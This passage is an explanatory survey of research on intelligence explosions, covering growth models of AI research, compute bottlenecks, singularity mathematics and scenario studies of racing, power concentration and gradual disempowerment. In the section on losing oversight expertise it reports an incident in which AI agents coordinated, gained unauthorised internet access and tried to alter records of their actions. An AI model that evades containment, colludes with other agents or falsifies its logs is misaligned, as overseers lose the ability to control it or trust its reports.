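Knowing r = λ/β exactly would show whether progress accelerates but not how quickly, which depends on λ − β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, whereas economists usually expect duplicated work to keep λ at or below 1. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, then β is about 0.72, and the growth rate takes about 23 months to rise tenfold instead of 17.

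A forecaster can therefore use this model to say what would make AI progress accelerate, but not yet when a given level of AI would arrive. Better measurements could narrow the range of possible dates. This uncertainty differs from the difficulty of foreseeing a smarter inventor's designs, because the unknowns are measurable features of the research process.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis assumes sustained, rapid growth in intelligence, and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for this assumption. His reasons for doubt include the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, bottlenecks in research, and physical limits on resources.

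*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence on the question in its title. According to the summary in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), it found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. In the growth equation, this means that β is above 0.

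The equation already includes that effect, so the evidence does not rule out acceleration. Once AI can do the research, better AI software produces more AI researchers, whereas a better variety of wheat does not produce more plant breeders. Better computer chips have long helped engineers design chips, but people still had to do much of the work. To show that AI progress would slow after full automation, a sceptic needs evidence that β is greater than λ, not only that β is positive.

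Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is still a good objection to a confident prediction. Ho and Whitfill put most of their probability above the threshold, but they have limited confidence in their data and model, and they recommend experiments instead of further analysis of historical records.

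The historical data may also make r look too high. Computing power grew quickly during the years these estimates cover, and some software improvements, such as the transformer, help much more when developers train with a lot of computing power. An analyst who credits such gains to software alone will overestimate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues note errors in the other direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and a large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one exceptional researcher.

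### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

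Ho and Whitfill made a rough correction for this. They estimated that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and one-third on researchers, and used these shares to measure how much each input contributes. Doubling the researchers without adding chips then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. The correction divides r by three, which lowers the central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.63. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

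The calculation that gives a tenfold speed-up in 17 months ignores possible bottlenecks from computing power and data, which Chan and colleagues say they left out for simplicity. If λ were cut to a third of 1.40 to account for them, with everything else unchanged, the nine doublings would take more than 23 years. Progress need not be that slow, because companies keep buying chips, but part of the speed would then come from the added chips rather than the software loop.

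The correction assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). In a restaurant kitchen with a fixed number of ovens, extra cooks keep raising output if they can serve more cold dishes. If every dish needs an oven, which corresponds to σ below 1, output soon stops rising.

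In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research by fitting two versions of a model to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depended on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues write that if they must, the limited data suggest that software progress alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

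*Estimating the Substitutability Between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, a forum version of the same study, works out how growth depends on σ. If σ is above 1, chips do not limit research in the long run, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if β were negative, meaning that each percentage improvement became easier to find than the one before.

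More efficient software doesn't necessarily remove the bottleneck. If it halves the computing power needed for an experiment but also makes it worthwhile to train models twice as large, a full-scale experiment needs as much computing power as before. Researchers could avoid this problem by learning to predict from small experiments what will work in large models. They already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how far it can go. A reader of the forum version suggested that companies might gain little by adding more researchers of the same quality, while faster or more capable researchers could still make up for a shortage of chips.

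A bottleneck can also take effect only after progress has sped up greatly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case with σ of about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. A year's progress at today's speed would then take 12 days, which is more than fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion. If the two inputs have equal weight, the limit in this formula is 4 times today's speed when σ is about 0.67 and about 1,000 times when σ is about 0.91. Modest errors in measuring σ therefore produce very different forecasts.

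The dispute also matters for controlling AI development. If software progress requires ever more chips, a government that controls the chip supply can slow AI down. If not, a company could speed up its progress using the data centres it already owns.

### Growth towards infinity

When r is above 1, software quality in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which is impossible in reality. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the first nine doublings take about 17 months and the infinitely many later ones fit into the next two, so quality would reach infinity about 19 months after full automation. On a graph, the curve would rise towards a vertical line, called a *vertical asymptote*. Mathematicians call the point where this happens a singularity.

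The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that any researcher in the field expects this to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he asked what conditions would produce an asymptote. He began with the general form

dA/dt = k × A^p

where p is the *growth exponent*. In the model above, p equals 1 + λ − β, or 1.39. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date. In this family of equations, any growth that stays faster than exponential therefore ends in a singularity.

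Ord showed that this is a feature of the family, not of fast growth in general. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A × log A

One way to get this equation is to let A be the number of AI researchers and assume that each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because researchers contribute slightly more when they have more colleagues to learn from. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value, so the exponent grows exponentially. Starting from 10, A passes 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it is finite at every date.

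To find out whether an equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) leads to a singularity, one adds up the time that each small increase in A takes:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ upwards

If the total is finite, there is a singularity. The total is finite for A^1.39, but for A log A it grows without limit, though very slowly.

### The time each improvement takes

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better system immediately began work on the next. Real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in about ten steps a second. In AI, a step may take months, since developers have to design, train and test a new system. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*.

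If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount to A, so A can't reach infinity, however large those amounts are. A singularity requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the steps must get shorter quickly enough. If they last a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. Steps that last a year, a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, also keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

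The size of the improvements matters far less than how fast the generation time shrinks. Ord proved that if the generation time shrinks fast enough, adding the same fixed amount at every step is sufficient for a singularity. The sum of the improvements only has to grow without limit, which rules out gains that start at 10% and halve at each step.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a new way to make chips may take decades, and improving pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, takes months. An AI system can revise its supporting software in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs take three months or more, although developers can sometimes keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

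*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) applies a similar argument to experiments. A more intelligent researcher chooses better hypotheses but still has to wait for each test. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units of time to finish in a digital field and about 900 in a physical one. Most of this difference comes from the set-up, in which physical tests take 100 times as long. Luuk also assumes that intelligence can't shorten the tests, although better researchers often invent quicker ones.

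A minimum generation time would keep AI from becoming infinitely capable in a finite time, but progress could still be dangerously fast. With a three-month minimum, AI could become 16 times better in a year if each generation were twice as good as the last, or 10,000 times better if each were ten times as good. Ord adds that research running at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the progress curve kept its ordinary shape.

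He considers it plausible that progress will start on the familiar exponential path set by human researchers, then speed up as AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually it would level off. A forecaster who knew the minimum generation time and the gain per generation could extrapolate the fast exponential phase. The transition between the two exponentials would be harder to predict, and people would have to decide during it whether to slow the process down.

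### Ceilings and the choice of measure

Most processes that grow exponentially eventually slow down and trace an S-curve. Nearly everyone who works on these models agrees that an intelligence explosion would do the same. Chan and colleagues, for example, accept that r must fall below 1 at some point, because AI will run into computational and physical limits. Researchers disagree about how far away those limits are.

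The early part of the curve gives little warning. The simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, follows the equation

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. When A is a hundredth of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without any ceiling. Measurements of AI progress are much too rough to detect this. A forecaster would see a clear slowdown only after A had come within a small multiple of the ceiling.

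Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks as a method, and of the available training data. AI that speeds up AI research could stall well below the highest intelligence physically possible. It could also multiply today's capabilities many times before any ceiling slowed it.

The shape of the curve also depends on how researchers measure progress. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo ratings. But a fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by odds, and neither description is more correct. Ord shows that switching from a measure to its logarithm can change whether growth looks exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity.

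Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time a system works on one kind of task before making a mistake becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on that kind of task, though it may still be unable to do other tasks.

Ord concludes that an explosion would be hard to detect early. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on its whole future path, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm a singularity nor rule it out. If AI capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern would never produce a singularity. Near the thresholds, tiny differences in the parameters lead to completely different outcomes. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would at least give outsiders evidence about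 how quickly the loop can run.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The growth equation above describes research after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already helps research enough to keep accelerating its own progress. They focus on *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute do not grow. This is a weaker condition than an "intelligence explosion", a term they reserve for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

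They describe each link in the feedback loop by an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its overall strength. In the model used for their estimate, acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

For the return to research, they compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. (If Chan and colleagues had started from this slower rate of software progress, their tenfold speed-up would have taken about 29 months instead of 17.)

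Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Past data imply a value of about 6.5 for the response of capability to software efficiency. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index would have to increase research productivity by at least 15%.

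They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

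The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people's own impressions. Productivity on tasks that engineers do themselves also overstates the effect on research as a whole, which depends on chips as well as labour. Both problems suggest the loop is weaker than 9% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of software progress. One, which counts all kinds of improvement, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula, with the rest unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Another estimate, 2.5-fold a year for pretraining the largest models, raises it to about 18%. Their conclusion that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration is therefore reasonable, but it depends on a contested estimate of software progress.

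The paper also reports signs that the loop is getting stronger. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI has sharply increased the share of its research computing power that runs AI coding systems. Because the estimate is an average over 16 points, the current figure could already be higher if early versions added little and recent ones a great deal. The paper does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and it calls this product of elasticities arguably the most important measurement to track for judging whether that will happen.

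### Spurts and wider loops

Acceleration can start and then stop. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at some parts of research than others. Parts where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making software run faster, will probably improve first.

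They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve AI software, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve faster while broad ones kept improving at their old pace. Mathematics and programming might then change within months, while less predictable work away from computers would change much more slowly. A forecaster who watched only the general economy could miss the start of the acceleration.

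Other feedback loops could restart progress when the software loop stalls. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of such loops, including those through chips and economic output. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. According to Cunningham and colleagues' account of this work, progress accelerates only if the combined strength of all the links is high enough. This strength is measured by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that lists how strongly each part of the network speeds up every other part, and it must exceed 1.

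Someone who studies only software or only hardware research can miss acceleration caused by the links between them. Suppose, for illustration, that each field has a feedback of 0.6 on itself, too weak to sustain acceleration. If each also affects the other with a strength of 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and progress slows. If the cross-effect is 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1, and both fields accelerate.

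Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome the slowdown from tasks that are hard to automate. But they know of no data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow research. Outsiders can see companies building the factories and power supplies that the slower hardware loops need. Software automation happens mostly inside companies, which use their newest systems internally first, so it could advance a long way before outsiders saw it.

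## Scenario studies of faster technology and weaker steering

Models of AI research do not show whether faster progress in AI would also speed up advances in medicine, energy or weapons. Researchers have mostly explored that question with scenarios, in which they assume that AI systems can do research, work out what would follow, and ask whether people and institutions could keep up.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect decisions about that technology to get worse because people would not speed up with it.

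### A century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

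The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If people also thought, talked and voted ten times faster, the same events would only happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven case to a century in which technology changes at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Using AI to design vaccines faster would not shorten this notice period.

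### How much research a century takes

To judge whether such a speed-up is likely, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the economists' growth equation to technology as a whole:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. S is research effort by people and AI systems, and α is a constant. The values of λ and β, 0.75 and 2.4, come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' work on ideas getting harder to find. The ratio λ/β is only about 0.31, so technology in general could not drive its own acceleration the way AI software might. Acceleration would require a rapidly growing supply of AI systems doing research.

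The required growth follows in four steps.

1. Research effort now grows by about 4% a year. In the long run this makes technology grow by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.
2. A century's progress in a decade needs ten times that rate. To reach it at once, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
3. Because ideas get harder to find, effort must then keep growing by 40% a year to hold the new pace. Over ten years that multiplies it by about 29.
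4. Together, 21.5 × 29 comes to roughly 620.

If the growth is spread over the decade instead of starting with a jump, effort must roughly double every year, which multiplies it by about 1,000 over the ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could easily supply this. In 2025 they estimated that the total cognitive work of AI systems was growing 25-fold a year, with larger and more efficient training contributing a factor of 10 and extra computing power to run the trained models a factor of 2.5. They call this 600 times faster than the growth of human research, comparing an annual increase of 2,400% with one of 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, because AI's cognitive work doubles in under three months and human research effort in nearly 18 years.

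In their conservative scenario, growth in research effort slows to fivefold a year once AI systems collectively match human researchers. Research effort still rises about ten-million-fold in a decade, which the equation equates to more than 300 years of progress.

That result depends heavily on how well very large numbers of researchers can work in parallel. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a formula in which the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress only about 13 times, even if ideas do not get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, they acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this formula. Researchers can't tell from the historical data which formula is right at such a scale, because human research effort grew only about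 20-fold between 1930 and 2020.

### Laboratories, factories and robots

Research also requires equipment, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs to their equation and give them a 30% share of research effort, based on what companies spend. If those inputs don't grow, the necessary increase in cognitive work rises from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

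This version of the equation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If the elasticity is lower, a shortage of equipment limits progress no matter how much thinking is added, as a fixed stock of chips might limit AI research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI scientists could design much better experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories. Human workers directed by the AI scientists could run them at first, and robots could take over later.

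They add that overall progress is an average, so fast fields could make up for slow ones. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance quickly while drug development lagged. But a decade with a century of progress in mathematics and fifteen years of progress in medicine would be very different from the years 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten.

Robots could eventually remove part of the physical limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an *industrial explosion*, in which automated factories build more factories, robots and power plants without depending on human workers. Suppose each factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and owners devote three-quarters of their factories to doing so. The number of factories would then grow by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

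MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the industrial explosion to start gradually, while people are still building the first capable robots. Governments could slow it by withholding permits, but one country that waived them might soon own most of the world's industry.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Chan and colleagues point out that faster technology leaves countries less time to agree to slow or forgo a dangerous capability, and less time to adapt to it.

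One could hope to leave most of these problems to a superintelligence, which can solve them if it does what people want. If it doesn't, the other problems hardly matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some technologies. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, because it will probably arrive late, when people will have much better advice.

But some dangers would arrive before the help. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government or an AI company, and would then control any superintelligence developed later.

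Other choices become hard to reverse before anyone builds a superintelligence. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could determine how large drone armies become. Countries may also agree on new rules for outer space by around 2027, and the last major space treaty has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Training officials and negotiating treaties also take years, and a superintelligence might not speed them up much. Elected leaders usually serve terms of several years, so voters may already have chosen the people who will be in office during the fastest changes.

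MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest gaining time by bringing forward some of the progress in AI software. If developers find more of the available improvements now, fewer will remain to cause a sudden jump after AI takes over the research. This would give people longer to use good AI advice before the most dangerous inventions appear. It would also start the acceleration earlier, so it helps only if the time gained during the fast stage is worth more than the time lost beforehand.

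### Viruses and vaccines

Chan and colleagues explain why defences may accelerate less than threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one patient after another. If threats and defences accelerated equally, people might keep up even with very fast technology.

Suppose, for example, that a vaccine takes 12 months to design and another 12 to produce and distribute, and that someone creates a dangerous new virus every ten years. If AI makes designing both vaccines and viruses ten times faster, the complete response takes just over 13 months instead of 24, but a new virus appears every year. Society responds faster to each virus but still falls behind, because the next one arrives before everyone has been vaccinated against the last.

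People can avoid this race by putting defences in place beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiles of protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. These would work against many viruses, so nobody would have to predict the particular one.

The balance between attack and defence varies by field. In computer security, software can both find weaknesses and repair them, so Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack, although organisations are often slow to install repairs. The order of inventions also matters, because AI that can help make a biological weapon is much more dangerous if it arrives before reliable safeguards against misuse.

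### Losing the expertise to oversee research

Chan and colleagues repeat Clark's warning that people who stop doing research may lose the skill to judge it. They add that people would have fewer opportunities to find faults. An engineer who trains a model, for example, may notice an odd result that never appears in a report to managers. With fewer such checks, a system with harmful goals might tamper with the development of its successors.

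They cite OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as an example of how containment can fail. About 1,200 AI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and tried to alter the records of their actions. Skilled people still ran the research at the time, so the incident is evidence that AI systems can evade supervision, but not that engineers have already lost their expertise.

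Skills could also disappear before AI can replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people invest less in learning a skill when they expect machines to take it over. The resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more necessary, which discourages training further.

Radiology shows the danger of acting too early on a forecast about AI. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. If hospitals had followed his advice, they would now be short of radiologists. A bad forecast could therefore weaken control even where the technology develops slowly.

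### Two rivals in a race

Competition can make people give up safety even when they understand the risk. Suppose two equally capable companies, A and B, are developing powerful AI. The leader will gain 10 and the other company 2. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of leading, so each can expect to gain 6 on average.

Either company can race by skipping safety tests. A company that races against a cautious rival always takes the lead. But racing can cause a disaster that leaves both companies with a gain of 0. The chance of disaster is zero if both are cautious, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. The table lists each company's expected gain, with Company A's first.

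| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1.6 | 3.6, 3.6 |

If B is cautious, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 3.6 by racing and 1.6 by being cautious. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 3.6 each, although each would get 6 if both were cautious. An observer who knows the payoffs can predict this outcome with confidence, but neither company can change it alone.

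The prize for leading strongly affects whether a company gains by racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters believe that the first to automate AI research will gain overwhelming power. They expect faster research to widen any gap, so that even a small lead becomes impossible to close. If the leader in the example gets 12 and the other company gets nothing, a company that races alone expects 9.6. It would gain by racing unless the risk of disaster exceeded 50%, compared with 40% under the original prizes.

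An agreement to share the gains has the opposite effect. If the leader gets 7 and the other company 5, a lone racer expects 5.6, less than the 6 it could expect by staying cautious. A cautious company facing a racer expects 4, more than the 3.6 it would get by racing too. Caution is now the better choice whatever the rival does, even though the total prize and the risks are the same.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a bargain that would guarantee the United States and China each a share of the world's future resources. While neither knows who will win, each should prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The winner would have no reason to agree afterwards, so the countries would have to sign early and find a way to make the promise binding.

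Real rivals can also watch each other and retaliate. In a long competition, a company that breaks an agreement gains only briefly before its rival starts racing too, so it may be better off keeping its word. This incentive disappears if the first violation decides the contest. Cooperation is therefore harder when companies believe that a lead would be decisive, even if they are wrong.

Chan and colleagues warn that a country which expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead might threaten or attack it first. The table leaves out this option.

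### Power in fewer hands

Very fast growth can turn a small lead into a large one even if both sides follow the same path. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²), which grows faster than any exponential. If country A is one unit of time ahead of country B, its economy is e^(2t+1) times as large, or about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. With exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

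The example does not account for others copying the technology. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate that openly available AI models trail the best closed ones by four months. If AI progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, those four months would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, so the technology would also have to spread faster to preserve those checks.

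Within a country, even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that an army of obedient AI-controlled machines would end this dependence. A constitution would still divide power on paper, but the people who would enforce it could no longer halt the government by refusing to cooperate.

In this scenario, a few people might steer technology very effectively, while everyone else would have lost the ability to do so. For instance, a group that controlled all the world's advanced AI could halt a dangerous line of research overnight, but it could also continue research that most people wanted to stop. Whether humanity has lost control in that case depends on whose decisions count as humanity's.

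### Disempowerment without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI system trying to seize power. They start from the reasons why economies and governments serve people. Citizens influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on their labour and thought to function.

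In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of economic output, and around 60% of output pays for labour. Companies want customers, who have money mainly because companies need workers. If AI systems replace the workers, by default those workers lose their income, and companies have less reason to produce what those workers want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in politics. A government that collects most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies needs its citizens' work less, and so has less incentive to represent them. These changes could reinforce each other. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

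A firm could gradually lose control to AI without any single step looking like a loss of control. It might let AI choose its suppliers because its competitors save money that way, and later let AI plan its investments because human managers are slower. Firms that insist on human approval of each decision would lose business. The owners could foresee each step and still find it too costly to refuse.

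The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. The argument also depends on who owns the AI companies. If citizens owned them through pension funds or the state, they could still decide what the machines produced.

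Retired people are a partial comparison. They live on savings and public pensions, and politicians compete for their votes although most of them no longer work. But their societies depend on other people's work. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a society in which almost nobody has the leverage that comes from work, and they acknowledge that the importance of this leverage is hard to judge because no one has ever seen a society without it.

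*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a political revolt against automation could stop it halfway. This might also come too late, if people had already forgotten how to run the systems they wanted back.

### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that fast progress in AI need not quickly transform everything else. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains their view further. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They claim that a long chain of events lies between a new AI capability and its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it.

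Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, divides this chain into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, a few people adopt them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. For instance, a language model that can write code is not yet a tool programmers can rely on, and a company that buys the tool may have to reorganise its teams before it benefits.

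Factory electrification, one of Narayanan's examples, took decades, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. Some institutions barely adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Even a free improvement can spread slowly. They report that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's more capable "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until OpenAI made the switch automatic.

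These examples suggest that adoption sets the pace of technological change more than invention does, as O'Reilly, a technology publisher, concludes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They apply this idea to self-improving AI, which can rewrite its own software but cannot remove outside limits on what it may do or how quickly customers accept it. They therefore doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, and think governments should worry more about how people use AI than about how fast companies develop it.

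Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because researchers need time for experiments, manufacturers need specialised materials, and companies have to comply with regulation. They also accept that AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

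Slow adoption protects less when few people need to adopt the technology. An AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training. A criminal group can attack a hospital's computers without waiting for an industry to reorganise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, before any customers had access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor could count such a test as a kind of use and argue for tighter limits on what agents can reach. But those limits would have to apply inside the developer, much earlier than product rules do.

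Competition could also remove some of the barriers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the economic and military rewards would persuade at least one country to relax its rules. The example of air traffic control suggests that large rewards are not always enough. But countries might feel more pressure over weapons than over air traffic control, and a military can adopt new technology without waiting for consumers.

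Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about steering than about prediction. They think technical progress is easier to foresee than its social effects, which arise from the way many people use a technology. Few observers expected chatbots to encourage some users' delusions, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened by 2025. They recommend *resilience*, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to harms nobody foresaw.

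### AI that helps people steer

AI could overwhelm institutions, but it could also make them faster and better informed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to produce reliable forecasts, check claims as people make them and predict the effects of proposed laws. Chan and colleagues add that AI could speed up research on safety as well as on new capabilities.

AI might weaken the incentives to race by helping rivals reach agreements. Rivals often fail to agree because each would have to reveal secrets, or because neither trusts the other to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries sending AI negotiators that share confidential information, settle on a deal and then erase everything except its terms. Other AI systems could verify that both sides comply.

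How much this helps depends on several things that faster research does not guarantee. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that good forecasters with simple tools already extract nearly all the available information, so extra computation would not give AI the decisive advantage it gives in chess. If they are right, AI would improve political forecasting much less than it speeds up research.

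Leaders may also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty, and that security rules can keep the best AI systems out of government offices. People who know that AI can argue persuasively for anything might distrust all its arguments, including the sound ones.

Chan and colleagues describe reliably supervising AI with other AI as an unsolved problem. An AI supervisor that shares the faults of the system it watches could approve that system's mistakes, and a person who can't understand what either system is doing would have no easy way to tell.

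### How much a scenario can establish

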